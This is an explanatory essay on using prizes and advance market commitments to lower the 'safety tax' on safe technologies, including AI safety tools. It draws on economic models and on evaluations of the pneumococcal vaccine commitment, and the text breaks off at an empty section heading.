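# Advance market commitments and prizes for making safe technologies cheap

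## What pull funding is and why the price of safety matters

Pull funding is money that a funder pays only when someone delivers a specified result. Its best-known forms are the prize and the advance market commitment (AMC), a binding promise to buy, or subsidise purchases of, a future product that meets a set specification. Economists developed the AMC in the early 2000s for vaccines against diseases of poor countries, where people badly needed the vaccines but could pay very little for them. Companies later adopted it to buy carbon removal, the capture and storage of carbon dioxide already in the air. More recently, a few writers have suggested using it for tools that make artificial intelligence (AI) safer.

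Those suggestions depend on whether a funder can make a safe technology cheap enough that people adopt it without any agreement to do so. When a safe technology costs more than an unsafe one that does the same job, a government can order everyone to use the safe one, or users can agree to use it. Both take time and policing, and anyone who stays outside the rule or agreement can undercut the rest.

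### Push and pull

Most philanthropic research money is push funding, which pays for research or construction in advance, usually through a grant. In *On how to improve world health*, the economist Michael Kremer (2004) explains that push programmes subsidise the inputs to research, while pull programmes reward its outputs. He illustrates the risks of push funding with a malaria vaccine programme run by the US Agency for International Development. In 1984 the agency announced a breakthrough and expected a vaccine to be ready for use within five years. It spent $60 million on the programme, but some of the grant money went elsewhere, the project director took kickbacks, and the research produced little.

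Fraud is the extreme case. More commonly, Kremer argues, a funder cannot watch everything grant recipients do, so recipients may drift towards problems of theoretical interest or towards the next grant application. Applicants also know their own odds of success better than the funder does, and have every reason to overstate them. A firm that is paid only once it has a working vaccine gains nothing by overstating its odds, since it would mislead only itself and its investors.

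Pull funding moves the risk of failure to the developer. *Market Shaping Resources*, a guide from the University of Chicago's Market Shaping Accelerator, lists this as an advantage because firms know more about their chances than a funder does. But firms want payment for carrying risk. If a project costs $10 million and has a one in four chance of working, a developer offered less than $40 million would lose money on average. In practice the reward must be higher still, to make up for the years of waiting and the fear of ending up with nothing. *AI safety prizes*, a July 2026 blog post by Delaney, adds that some would-be innovators are too poor or too cautious to work on those terms, and suggests combining the two kinds of funding.

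Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe pull funding as a supplement to push funding, such as grants. Pull funding suits cases where the funder knows what it wants but not who will make it or how. Much basic research has to stay with grants, because a funder can't commit to buying a discovery that nobody can yet describe.

### Prizes, commitments and contracts

Funders have four main instruments to choose from. They differ most in who loses money when the product fails.

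| Instrument | What the funder does | When money moves | Who bears the risk of failure | What the terms must fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | Announces a sum for whoever first or best meets a stated goal | After the judges name a winner | Every contestant, including the losers of a successful contest | The goal, the test and the judges |
| Advance market commitment | Promises to buy, or to top up the price of, products that meet the specification | With each sale of a qualifying product | The developers | Product requirements, price, maximum subsidy, later price, who settles disputes |
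| Offtake agreement | Contracts with a named supplier for future output at an agreed price | On delivery | The supplier and its investors | Quantity, price, dates, measurement, grounds for leaving |
| Prepurchase | Buys a small quantity from a named supplier | Before delivery | The buyer, for the sum it has paid | Quantity, price and the evidence that the method could work |

The 2026 essay *Pulling on AI safety with money* takes the Netflix Prize, one of the simplest inducement prizes, as its model. Netflix offered a million dollars for an algorithm that predicted users' film ratings with an error below a set level. Three years later, three teams combined and won it.

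A prize suited Netflix, which needed one algorithm, but a funder who wants millions of doses of a vaccine year after year needs something else. *Making Markets for Vaccines*, a 2005 report by a working group that Kremer co-chaired at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, objected that a prize goes entirely to the winner, gives nobody a reason to improve on the winning product, and does nothing to get the product to the people who need it.

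It proposed an AMC instead. In the group's example, for each of the first 200 million vaccine treatments, a poor country would pay $1 and the sponsors would add $14. A developer could therefore receive up to $3 billion. In return, it would have to keep selling at a low fixed price, called the tail price, after the subsidy ran out. Barder, Kremer and Williams stress that such a scheme allows both a high reward for the developer and a low price for the user, two goals that people usually think conflict.

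The country's $1 payment covers a small part of the bill and also tests demand for the vaccine. If countries don't want the vaccine, they keep their dollar and the sponsors owe nothing. Kremer and colleagues call this a market test, which protects sponsors from paying for a product that meets every technical requirement but is of no use to anyone. An AI safety tool could easily have the same problem.

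The promise has to be binding because of the hold-up problem, in which a supplier invests too little because it expects buyers to force the price down once the investment is made. The Center for Global Development quoted a senior drug executive whose "worst nightmare" was to discover an AIDS vaccine, since the company would have to give it away. For this reason, the working group's plan included draft contracts and independent adjudicators.

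Offtake agreements are narrower, because the buyer picks the supplier before the product exists. Frontier, a carbon removal buyers' group owned by the payments company Stripe, uses both offtakes and prepurchases. In Frontier's *Request for offtake proposals* (2023), an offtake was worth roughly $10 million to $50 million, paid on delivery, while a prepurchase was worth $500,000, paid up front. The offtake contracts also set out how the parties will measure and verify the removal, and when a buyer may withdraw from a project that is late or falls short, according to Trellis' *Here's the contract Stripe, Shopify, Meta and Alphabet use for carbon removal*.

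Under a strict definition, a prepurchase hardly counts as pull funding, because the buyer pays before receiving anything. Frontier's *Apply for innovation funds* offers prepurchases alongside research grants of broadly similar size. A prepurchase is a cheap way to find out whether a new method deserves a bigger order.

Frontier calls its whole programme an AMC, and like the vaccine plan it aims to guarantee demand for something unproven. But the vaccine plan set its price in advance, and the choice of product depended on a published specification and the countries' demand. Frontier's staff vet the suppliers and agree a price with each one, so expert judgement partly replaces a specification. Frontier's model may be more useful for AI, because choosing a trustworthy supplier is sometimes easier than writing a requirement that nobody can game.

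### The safety tax

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost, or lost performance, of a safe AI system compared with an equally capable one without the safety measures. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) takes the term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The tax can also take the form of extra computing power, as when a developer runs a second model to check the first one's actions, or of lost time, as when a developer holds back a release for testing.

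The tax can also be close to zero, or even negative. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. Hardly anyone will buy one that performs well but is unsafe, so the manufacturer has to make it safe to sell it. A funder isn't needed there, but may be where customers cannot see the danger or where it falls on somebody else.

According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry, Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get people to pay it, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce it. In his talk *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) discussed reducing it by designing algorithms that are easier to align and by finding ways to turn existing algorithms into aligned ones.

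Pull funding can help pay the extra cost of a safe technology or reduce that cost. A subsidy on each purchase covers part of it for the developer for as long as the money lasts. If the promise of sales also leads a supplier to find a cheaper way of making the product, the extra cost falls and can stay lower after the funding ends.

### How a lower price could replace a treaty

In a hypothetical market, five AI developers of equal size compete, and a safety measure costs each of them 8% of revenue. A developer that adopts it gains 3% of revenue, say from fewer embarrassing failures. Its adoption also makes an accident that would hurt the whole industry less likely, which is worth 2% of revenue to each of its four rivals.

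One developer's adoption is then worth 3 + (4 × 2) = 11% in total, more than the 8% it costs. If all five adopt, each comes out 3% ahead. But none will adopt alone, because the adopter pays 8% and keeps only 3%. A promise to adopt would not hold either, because once the other four have adopted, a developer that quietly drops the measure saves 8% and loses 3%, leaving it 5% better off. People often propose treaties and inspections for problems like this.

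If the cost falls to 2%, each developer spends 2% to gain 3%, whatever the others do. All five therefore adopt without a signed agreement.

In this example, the funder only needs to bring the cost below the 3% that the developer keeps for itself. A cut from 8% to 4% would not change any developer's decision. If engineers can't cut it further, the funder can still cover the remaining gap, but it will have to pay each developer a little over 1% of revenue every year for as long as it wants the measure in place.

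The example assumes that price is the obstacle. A real developer may skip a safety measure because its engineers don't trust it, or because installing it would mean showing secrets to outsiders, and a lower price would solve neither problem. The example also assumes that every developer gains the same 3%. A developer that gains only 1% will still skip the measure when it costs 2%, and for some dangers, one developer without the measure is enough to cause harm. The supplier also has to keep the price low after the subsidy ends, which is the reason for writing a tail price into the contract.

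A further assumption is that skipping the measure brings no larger strategic gain, and this looks shakiest in AI. Suppose the first developer to reach some milestone captures a market worth 200% of a year's revenue, and skipping the measure raises a developer's chance of getting there first by one percentage point. That increase is worth 2% of a year's revenue, twice the net gain from adopting the measure, so the developer skips it. Jensen and colleagues start from the worry that developers that do not bear the full cost of a disaster may cut safety spending to improve their chance of being first. A cheaper safety measure reduces the temptation to skip it, but whether the reduction is enough depends on how much there is to win.

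### From vaccines to AI

Kremer and Rachel Glennerster made the case for AMCs in their 2004 book *Strong Medicine*. Drug companies were then doing very little for poor countries. By Kremer's figures, 13 of the 1,233 drugs licensed between 1975 and 1997 were for tropical diseases. The Center for Global Development's working group turned the idea into draft contracts in April 2005. The G7 finance ministers called the idea potentially powerful that June, according to the center's *Advance Market Commitment* page. The G8 heads of state endorsed it in July, according to *An Advance Market Commitment for AIDS Vaccines*, a paper from the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative.

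In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year. Suitable vaccines were already in late trials, so this was a close target, meaning a product that mainly needs production capacity. *Strong Medicine* had focused on distant targets such as malaria vaccines, which still needed research. The first big test of the AMC was therefore on the easier kind of target.

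Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey applied the idea to carbon removal in April 2022 by launching Frontier with $925 million, as ESG Today's *Carbon Removal Buyers Group Frontier Announces First $53 Million Offtake Agreement* reports. Stripe had worked on the design with people who helped craft the vaccine commitments, according to Devex's *How an AMC first used for vaccines can work for carbon removal*. The target has since grown to $1.8 billion by 2040, and Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* shows the AI developer Anthropic among the participating companies.

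AI safety came next, and the early discussion was about where to put the money. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a nonprofit funding platform, estimated that the world spends 100 to 1,000 times as much on AI as on making it safe, and expected billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares to become available for safety soon. By 2026 the proposals were more specific. Delaney suggested an AMC for a set number of devices that would restrict data centres to inference, which means running finished AI models rather than training new ones. *Pulling on AI safety with money* proposed spending a few million dollars on specifying and valuing outcomes before anyone commits billions.

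For any such plan to work, four questions need good answers:

1. Can the funder specify the product? Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution to the alignment problem in enough detail for a technical prize, and has more hope for hardware that verifies how others use their computing power.
2. Is there a buyer afterwards? Subsidies end. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* now requires every new deal to have a clear path to long-term demand, for instance from regulation or government procurement.
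3. Does buying lower the cost? Early orders may teach a supplier to produce cheaply. They may also just pay a high price for a while.
4. Does lower cost lead to adoption? The five invented developers adopt at 2% because the example leaves them no reason not to. Real ones may have several.

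## Economic theory of promises to buy

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, built the first formal model of an AMC. They found that even a large fund can have no effect on how much a supplier invests, and that the outcome depends on details such as who receives the interest on the fund. All three economists belonged to the expert group that helped design the pneumococcal programme, and their model supports a change the group had recommended. They are therefore hardly neutral, but their argument is mathematical, so readers can check each step.

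### How bargaining shrinks the factory

The model has three players: a firm that can make a vaccine, a poor country that needs the vaccine but can't pay for it, and a donor that buys it on the country's behalf. The firm spends R on research and K on each unit of yearly capacity, so a factory that makes Q doses a year costs KQ. It spends both sums before it sells anything and can't recover either. Each dose then costs c to make. For a close target, the firm has already done most of the research, so Kremer and colleagues set R aside at first and ask only how large a factory the firm will build.

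In the simplest form of the hold-up problem, the firm and the donor negotiate after the factory is built. They split the gains from trade, which are the donor's value for the doses minus the cost of making them. The firm's share is β, a number between zero and one that represents its bargaining power. The cost of the factory is not subtracted from the gains, because the firm has spent that money whether or not it makes a deal. The firm therefore pays the full cost of an extra unit of capacity but keeps only the share β of what the unit earns.

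Call P(Q) the donor's value for the last dose when the firm makes Q doses a year. It falls as Q rises. If the donor owned the firm, it would expand the factory until

P(Q) = c + rK,

where r is the interest rate and rK is the yearly cost of the money sunk in one unit of capacity. An independent firm stops where

P(Q) = c + rK/β.

If β is one half, the firm acts as though capacity cost twice as much as it does, and if β is near zero, it builds none.

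To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a dose costs $1 to make and the capacity to make one dose a year costs $20. At 5% interest, that capacity costs $1 a year. Suppose also that the donor values the last dose at $7 minus $1 for every million doses a year, and that the firm keeps a quarter of the gains. A donor that owned the firm would build capacity for 5 million doses a year, where the last dose is worth its full cost of $2. The independent firm builds capacity for only 2 million. At that size, another dose would be worth $5 and cost $1 to make, and the firm's quarter of the $4 gain would just cover the $1 for capacity.

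### Why a locked fund can still fail

Under the simplest advance market commitment (AMC), the donor sets aside a fund F before the firm invests. The donor uses the fund to pay the firm a subsidy s for each dose, on top of the price they negotiate, until the money runs out.

The donor has to lock this money away for that purpose alone. If it could spend the leftovers elsewhere, each dollar of subsidy would cost it a dollar, and it would bargain for a lower price to make up the loss. The firm would then earn no more than it would have without the promise. Kremer and colleagues therefore assume an escrow account whose administrator can't renegotiate with the donor. Giving the firm a right to sue over any diversion of the money would have the same effect.

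Locking the fund is necessary, but it isn't enough. Suppose the fund holds $100 million, pays $5 a dose and earns 5% interest. A firm that makes 2 million doses a year draws $10 million a year, and the fund lasts almost 14 years. A firm that makes 4 million draws $20 million a year and empties it in under six. The smaller factory collects about $139 million in all and the larger one about $115 million, because the money earns interest while it waits. Discounted to the day the factory opens, both sums are worth the same:

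(sQ/r)(1 − e^(−rT)) = F,

where T is the time at which the fund runs out. A larger Q shortens T and leaves the total at $100 million. After bargaining the firm keeps a quarter of that, $25 million, whatever the size of its factory, so it has no reason to build a bigger one. The other $75 million returns to the donor through a lower negotiated price. The donor is $25 million poorer and has no extra vaccine.

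The result changes a little if the interest goes to somebody outside the negotiation. This could be a bank, or donors who leave the buying to a separate agency, as they did in the pneumococcal programme. Money that waits in the fund now loses value for the firm, so a faster payout is worth something. The present value of the subsidy becomes

(sQ/r)(1 − e^(−rF/(sQ))),

which is about $78.7 million at 2 million doses a year and $88.5 million at 4 million. Doubling the factory brings in $9.8 million more, of which the firm keeps about $2.4 million, and the extra capacity costs $40 million. In the example, the firm would raise its capacity from 2 million to about 2.3 million. If the interest goes to the same donor that does the bargaining, even this small incentive vanishes, because the donor counts the lost interest as a cost of every sale and pushes the price down to recover it.

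### Tying the money to capacity

As a fix, the expert group recommended giving each firm a share of the fund in proportion to the supply it commits to. The donor sets a supply target, and a firm that supplies half of it can draw at most half the fund. A firm that builds a bigger factory then gets more money, and gets it sooner.

In the example, the donor does best under this rule with a fund of $160 million and a target of 4 million doses a year. Each extra million doses of capacity entitles the firm to another $40 million, of which it keeps $10 million. When capacity reaches 4 million doses, the firm's share of the ordinary gains from one more million has fallen to $10 million. The two sums add up to the $20 million that the extra capacity costs, so the firm builds up to the target and stops.

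The donor can do even better with an all-or-nothing contract, or "forcing contract", which pays only if the firm supplies a stated quantity. The payment need only be large enough to make the firm prefer signing to refusing, whereas a proportional subsidy pays the firm extra for every dose, including those it would have made anyway.

| Design, in the invented example | Fund | Capacity built, doses a year | Donor's net benefit, present value |
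|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | None | 2 million | $150 million |
| Untied fund that keeps its interest | $100 million | 2 million | $125 million |
| Fund tied to a target of 4 million doses | $160 million | 4 million | $200 million |
| All-or-nothing contract for 5 million doses | $90 million | 5 million | $240 million |

Kremer and colleagues say the US government's 2020 contract with Pfizer resembled this last design. The government agreed to pay about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, but only if regulators cleared it. Kremer and colleagues prefer contracts for doses to contracts for factories, since a firm paid to build a factory could build a shabby one and abandon it.

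Other clauses can affect capacity in ways a funder might not expect. If an untied fund also guarantees that the firm can sell its doses at the subsidised price, capacity can fall when the firm's bargaining power is low. The guarantee assures the donor of doses even if talks break down, so the donor can hold out for a lower price. Capping the price of later sales can increase capacity, because without a cap the firm gains from keeping doses scarce so that the donor will pay more for each one. The contract must also oblige the firm to supply a set amount, or the firm can threaten to withhold doses until the donor drops the cap.

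Having a separate agency buy the doses also weakens the firm's motive to keep them scarce. The firm gains from scarcity only to the extent that the negotiator it faces values the doses, so in the model the best negotiator is the one who values them least.

### When only the firm knows its costs

All the designs in the table require the donor to know the cost of production. The pneumococcal expert group spent heavily on interviews with industry and consultants but still struggled to narrow the range of cost estimates.

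Kremer and colleagues consider a firm whose production cost is either low or high, and only the firm knows which. The donor can offer the firm a choice of two contracts, one for a large quantity and one for a smaller quantity. When the firm has little bargaining power, a low-cost firm is tempted to pose as a high-cost one. To prevent this, the donor has to pay the low-cost firm extra and cut the quantity in the smaller contract below the efficient level. If costs turn out low, critics can call the firm's profit a giveaway, but the donor could have avoided it only by accepting fewer doses if costs had been high.

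When a product is worth far more than it costs, paying too little for it is usually a worse mistake than paying too much. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer and colleagues calculate that paying $3.50 a dose for pneumococcal vaccine was a better choice than paying $2 if the lower price carried at least a 4% risk that the firms would refuse to take part. That threshold depends heavily on what else the donors could have done with the savings. It also comes from weighing a small saving against a large and fairly well known loss of life, so the same reasoning may not apply to a safety tool whose benefit nobody has measured.

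### Close and distant targets

For a distant target, the firm also has to decide whether to spend R on research. That decision depends on the total reward, while the size of the factory depends on how much each extra dose adds to the reward. An untied fund can therefore work well for encouraging research even though it does nothing to increase capacity.

Suppose the vaccine in the example still needs $30 million of research. Without a commitment, the firm expects only $10 million in profit from later sales to cover that research, so it never starts. An $80 million fund, of which the firm keeps a quarter as profit, adds $20 million and lets it break even. The firm will still build capacity for only 2 million doses a year, so a donor that wants wide coverage has to add a capacity clause.

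In the model, research always succeeds once the firm has paid for it, so the model understates the cost of using a promise to buy to bring about a technology that is still far from ready. If the research had a one in four chance of working, and the firm built its factory only after success, the fund in the example would have to grow from $80 million to $440 million. The subsidy per dose would also have to rise so that the firm could collect the whole fund.

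A distant target also makes the specification harder to write. For a close target, the donor can look at the candidate products and set requirements that only good ones meet. The donor can't do this years before a product exists, so a firm might meet the specification with a useless product. Kremer and colleagues model this danger by assuming that the firm can skip the research and make such a product at no cost.

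The locked fund gives the donor a reason not to refuse such a product. If the donor refuses, the money stays in escrow and helps nobody, whereas if it agrees to "buy" the useless product, it can share the money with the firm. In the example, the firm would collect $20 million for a product that cost it nothing, but would only break even if it did the research, so it skips the research. Letting the donor interpret the specification strictly would not solve the problem, because the donor could then also reject good products, and the firm would fear hold-up again.

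In the original AMC plan's market test, the country makes a small copayment on each dose. This leaves the decision to buy with a party that gains nothing from emptying the fund. Kremer and colleagues call the test a "kill switch", and in the model even a tiny copayment works. With the test in place, the firm can earn the money only by doing the research.

The switch has weaknesses. It would fail if the firm could secretly refund the copayment, and in a variant of the model where the country negotiates directly with the firm, the firm can forgive part of the payment. If the copayment is too high, a country may turn down a good vaccine. Where the donor bargains alongside the country, the copayment lets the country veto the subsidy and so claim part of the firm's return, which weakens the firm's incentive to invest. Kremer and colleagues think the test may be unnecessary for a close target,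 whose usefulness buyers can already see.

Long before production, a firm may know no more than the donor about what a dose will cost, so the donor doesn't have to pay the firm to reveal its costs. A product still far from production can therefore sometimes cost the donor less than one close to it, even after the donor has covered the research. But this cost comparison leaves out another advantage the researchers probably have, which is knowing more than the donor about their chances of success.

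Politics tends to favour targets that can be met soon. Firms with a nearly finished product have more reason to lobby than firms with an early idea, and may press for a specification that shuts out their rivals. Politicians gain little from a success that comes after they leave office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several advance market commitments together, some for targets that can be met soon and some for distant ones.

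### One winner or several

Kremer and colleagues find that competition doesn't solve the capacity problem by itself, even though rival firms might be expected to rush to draw on the fund before it runs out. In their model, a fund tied to supply still raises capacity, but an untied fund that keeps its interest adds none, however many suppliers there are. A deal between the donor and one supplier is already enough to empty the fund, so a second supplier brings more doses but no more money. With two suppliers, each can expect a sixth of the fund however much capacity it builds.

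This result depends on the model's assumption that all parties bargain together and reach an efficient deal. A real fund that paid whoever delivered first might well start a race to build. Apart from any fund, the number of suppliers also affects how much they build. In the model, several suppliers always build more than a monopolist, though for some patterns of demand three build less than two.

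Funding research costs less when only one firm wins the reward. If two firms each have to spend $30 million on the same vaccine, the rewards must cover $60 million, and any money the donor reserves for later entrants reduces the prize for being first. The original AMC proposal therefore concentrated the reward on one supplier and relied on the contract to keep the later price low. According to Kremer and colleagues, the sponsors of the pneumococcal programme wanted several suppliers because they expected competition to hold prices down and protect against supply interruptions. The choice between one supplier and several depends partly on how much a funder trusts a contract to control a monopolist for a decade or more.

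Knowledge is also more scattered when there are more firms. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, describe two firms that could each develop the same product. One has low costs but has seen signs of weak demand, while the other has seen signs of strong demand but has high costs. Neither invests, although the low-cost firm would if it knew what its rival knew. Patents, prizes and simple auctions cannot pool such information.

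In theory, to pick the best firm and make it work at the right speed, a sponsor would offer a menu of contracts that combine fixed fees with prizes set separately for each firm. If only one firm can do the work and the sponsor knows the invention's value to society, a prize equal to that value is enough.

### What the model leaves out

The AMC model's results depend on β, the firm's share of the gains, which nobody can measure in advance. In the invented example, once β passes about 41%, a fund tied proportionally to supply is no longer worth the donor's money. The firm would build so much without help that the donor would mostly be paying for doses the firm would have supplied anyway.

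The model also treats the cost of a unit of capacity as fixed, so a well-designed promise leads to a bigger factory and more doses, but not to a cheaper way of making them. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect early orders to lower the cost of a safe technology. Cost data are needed to tell whether they do.

Countries that buy vaccines do not compete with each other, since one country loses nothing when another vaccinates its children. Models of AI firms therefore have to add the rivalry between developers.

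### Prizes, patents and grants

An AMC is one of several ways to pay for an invention, and economists compare them mainly by what information each requires and who must have it. Gallini and Scotchmer credit Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) with the first formal treatment of the question. Their own comparison starts by assuming that everyone knows what each invention would cost and what it is worth. A sponsor could then choose the best projects and pay on delivery out of general taxes. Patents would do worse because they fund research by charging the users of one product more than it costs to make, so some people who would pay that cost go without the product.

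Patents have an advantage when firms know more than sponsors. A firm that depends on sales for its income will drop a project if it expects nobody to want the product, so no official has to judge the idea. A prize can motivate as much effort without monopoly prices, but someone has to define the goal and set the sum. Wright argued that governments often can't do either, because they don't know an invention's value, or even that it is possible, until somebody has made it.

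Grants resemble prizes more than the contrast between push and pull funding suggests. The US National Institutes of Health pays researchers in advance and doesn't withhold the money if a project fails. Gallini and Scotchmer point out that researchers still have a reason to deliver, since their next grant depends on their record. This incentive works for researchers who expect to apply again but is weaker for a company that wants one large payment. Maurer and Scotchmer say that such mechanisms can only be compared within specific creative environments.

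In *Patent Buyouts*, Kremer (1998) looked for a way to use firms' knowledge without leaving a monopoly in place. He estimated that a new drug is worth 2.7 times the profit a monopolist could make from it, crudely assuming that people's willingness to pay is proportional to their income. Patents therefore reward original research too little. They also encourage copying. In one sample, rivals had imitated 60% of patented inventions within four years.

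Under his proposal, the government auctions a patent to find out what other firms think it is worth. It then offers the inventor at least twice that amount, to reflect the invention's wider value. The inventor may refuse. If the inventor accepts, the government usually makes the invention free for all to use. In a few cases chosen at random, the highest bidder buys the patent instead, which gives bidders a reason to bid honestly.

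The markup also makes inventors willing to sell when they know more than bidders about what a patent is worth. Suppose bidders know only that a patent is worth between $20 million and $100 million, while the inventor knows the exact figure. Without a markup, bidders fear that the inventor will sell only when the patent is worth less than they bid, so they offer $20 million and the inventor keeps the patent. With a markup of two, they bid $60 million, the government offers $120 million, and the inventor always sells.

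Kremer saw collusion as perhaps the main danger, because an inventor could bribe bidders to bid high and the bidders would seldom have to pay. Basing the government's offer on the third-highest bid makes such bribery harder. Another danger is that the government pays too little once the invention exists. South Carolina bought the rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin in 1802, then stopped paying, sued to get its money back and had him arrested. It reversed its position in 1804.

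Later work considers other ways to set the payment. Shavell and van Ypersele, in *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, conclude that patents have no fundamental advantage over government rewards, which could depend on sales. They also analyse a system that lets inventors choose between the two. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* models a buyout price that depends on how the product does in the market, and allows for inventors who inflate their sales to raise that price. Spulber (2014), in *Prices versus Prizes*, argues against replacing market prices with prizes because market prices carry signals that guide invention.

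Sales figures can misrepresent a product's value even when nobody manipulates them. Kremer imagines General Motors bolting a useless piece of metal onto a Chevrolet and claiming a reward because the car sells well. Weyl and Tirole (2012), in *Market Power Screens Willingness-to-Pay*, raise a more general objection, which applies directly to an AMC that pays a fixed sum per unit. If 10 million people value one product at $1 each and 1 million people value another at $20 each, the second is worth twice as much, but a subsidy of $2 per user pays its maker a tenth as much.

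The price customers are willing to pay can help distinguish good inventions from bad ones, so Weyl and Tirole let the reward depend on both price and quantity. It can range from a reward based on quantity alone, as in an AMC with a fixed subsidy, to what a patent holder would earn. They prove that full monopoly pricing is never best, because near the monopoly price, a further increase does almost nothing to sort good inventions from bad ones but still drives customers away. Ignoring price isn't best either, unless inventions are so good on average that a flat prize for any of them would be worthwhile. The best policy is closer to a patent when inventions vary widely in quality and when inventors respond strongly to rewards.

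Weyl and Tirole conclude that prizes suit medicines better than software. Clinical trials show roughly how much a drug does for each patient, while the value of a new program is often unclear until people have paid for it. Many AI safety tools probably resemble software in this respect. A funder that paid for each installation could reward a tool that every developer installs but none relies on. To guard against this, it could let suppliers charge developers a substantial price and pay more for tools that sell at higher prices. But developers would then face the high prices the subsidy was meant to remove.

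## Evaluations of vaccine purchase commitments

Under the pneumococcal AMC, vaccine supply to poor countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million in 2016. Evaluators agree on those figures but disagree about how much of the increase would have happened anyway and whether the donors paid too much.

### How the contracts worked

Donors pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the programme opened in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries. The World Bank managed the money and guaranteed it in case a donor failed to pay. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, ran the tenders and bought the doses.

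Seventy-three countries qualified, and the designers expected them to need 200 million doses a year. To take part, a company had to sign a ten-year contract to sell its vaccine for no more than $3.50 a dose, called the tail price. In return it received the same share of the $1.5 billion as the share of the 200 million doses it promised to supply each year, so companies that promised more doses earned more, as the economists had advised.

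The first tender, in 2010, was for 60 million doses a year. The drug companies Pfizer and GSK each promised 30 million of them. Each promise was 15% of 200 million doses, so each company earned 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

The companies received the subsidy as a top-up of $3.50 on their first doses, which brought the price to $7.00. Each company's $225 million covers the top-up for about 64 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million it had promised over ten years. The subsidy averages only 75 cents a dose over the whole contract. A company that sold all 300 million doses at $3.50 would take in $1.05 billion from ordinary sales, almost five times as much as from the subsidy.

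Gavi paid most of the ordinary price from its own budget, and the countries made a small copayment, initially $0.20 a dose. By March 2015, the AMC fund had paid out $851 million and Gavi had added more than $1.18 billion, according to Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015). To measure the AMC's effect, evaluators have to separate it from the effect of Gavi's larger contribution.

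Gavi's final evaluation of the programme, *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), explains that the purchase commitment was legally binding for only a small part of the doses. If countries ordered less than UNICEF had forecast, UNICEF moved the remaining doses to a later year of the contract, and the companies had to store them and wait to be paid.

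### Who evaluated the programme

Gavi commissioned three evaluations. The consultancy Dalberg studied the design in 2013, using more than 440 documents and 50 interviews, according to Market Bookshelf's *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines*. Boston Consulting Group evaluated the results halfway through, and Dalberg wrote the final evaluation. Kremer, Levin and Snyder published their own assessment in 2020. The main critic is the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which set out its case in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020).

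| Evaluation | Connection to the programme | Evidence | Vaccines used for comparison | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalberg, 2013 | Commissioned by Gavi | Documents and interviews | None | Covers the immediate effects of design choices, not health results |
| Boston Consulting Group, 2015 | Commissioned by Gavi | Over 100 documents, 57 interviewees, coverage data | Hib and rotavirus, among others | Faster uptake and more supply, but shortages and very little effect on research |
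| Kremer and colleagues, 2020 | Helped design it | Coverage data | Rotavirus | Coverage caught up with the world rate almost five years faster |
| MSF, 2020 | Outside critic | Earlier evaluations and annual reports | None | More supply, but high prices and little competition |
| Gavi, 2021 | Commissioned by Gavi, written by Dalberg | 71 interviews, over 80 documents, coverage data, a disease model | Hib, rotavirus and HPV | More supply and faster uptake, but no evidence of faster research and weak price competition |

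Gavi bought vaccines against Hib, rotavirus and HPV without an AMC. Hib is a bacterium that causes meningitis and pneumonia, rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and HPV is the virus that causes most cervical cancer.

None of these evaluators is a neutral outsider. Almost all of the 71 people interviewed for the final evaluation thought the programme had succeeded, but they included donors, manufacturers and Gavi staff. MSF did not respond to five invitations to contribute. Readers can check the coverage and price figures, which makes them more useful than these opinions.

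### More doses, after years of shortage

GSK told the final evaluators that it had invested $400 million in production capacity, and Pfizer reported investing more than $100 million. GSK said the AMC had given it the confidence to go ahead. However, both companies had planned some of this expansion before the programme began, and GSK's new plant in Singapore also made vaccines for other markets. Boston Consulting Group still concluded that each company built extra capacity because of the AMC. This conclusion is plausible, but it relies partly on statements from companies that were receiving the subsidy.

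The new capacity came too late for many countries. According to MSF, supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, delaying the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. An estimated 26 million children were born without access to it. Bangladesh and Nigeria each waited more than a year longer than planned.

Part of the shortfall came from a production problem at GSK in April 2013, which cut that year's supply by 14 million doses. But UNICEF had also chosen not to order everything that Gavi expected countries to need. Gavi's notice on the second tender explained that UNICEF was holding back part of the quantity to encourage new suppliers and obtain lower tail prices later. Pfizer and GSK had no reason to build capacity for orders that UNICEF was saving for other suppliers, and Boston Consulting Group found that they expanded less aggressively as a result. The economists'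 model similarly predicts that firms' capacity will follow their contracts.

The sponsors tried to get as many doses as possible from two existing suppliers while reserving money for a third. They never said which aim mattered more, and the final evaluators thought this might have slowed progress on both.

Poor forecasts made matters worse, although critics disagree about how. MSF blames early forecasts that were too low, whereas the final evaluation describes Gavi's and UNICEF's forecasts as consistently too high. Both could be right, because countries at first wanted the vaccine faster than companies could make it, but many were not ready for it later. They had not trained staff or prepared cold storage. UNICEF shipped fewer doses than it had originally planned in every year except 2011, but shipments during the shortage are a poor measure of demand.

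Both companies eventually stopped trusting the forecasts and made their own. One complained of a two-year delay in sales, during which it had to hold the stock. A funder that forecasts large sales but guarantees only a few leaves the supplier with the risk that the AMC should have removed.

### Little effect on research

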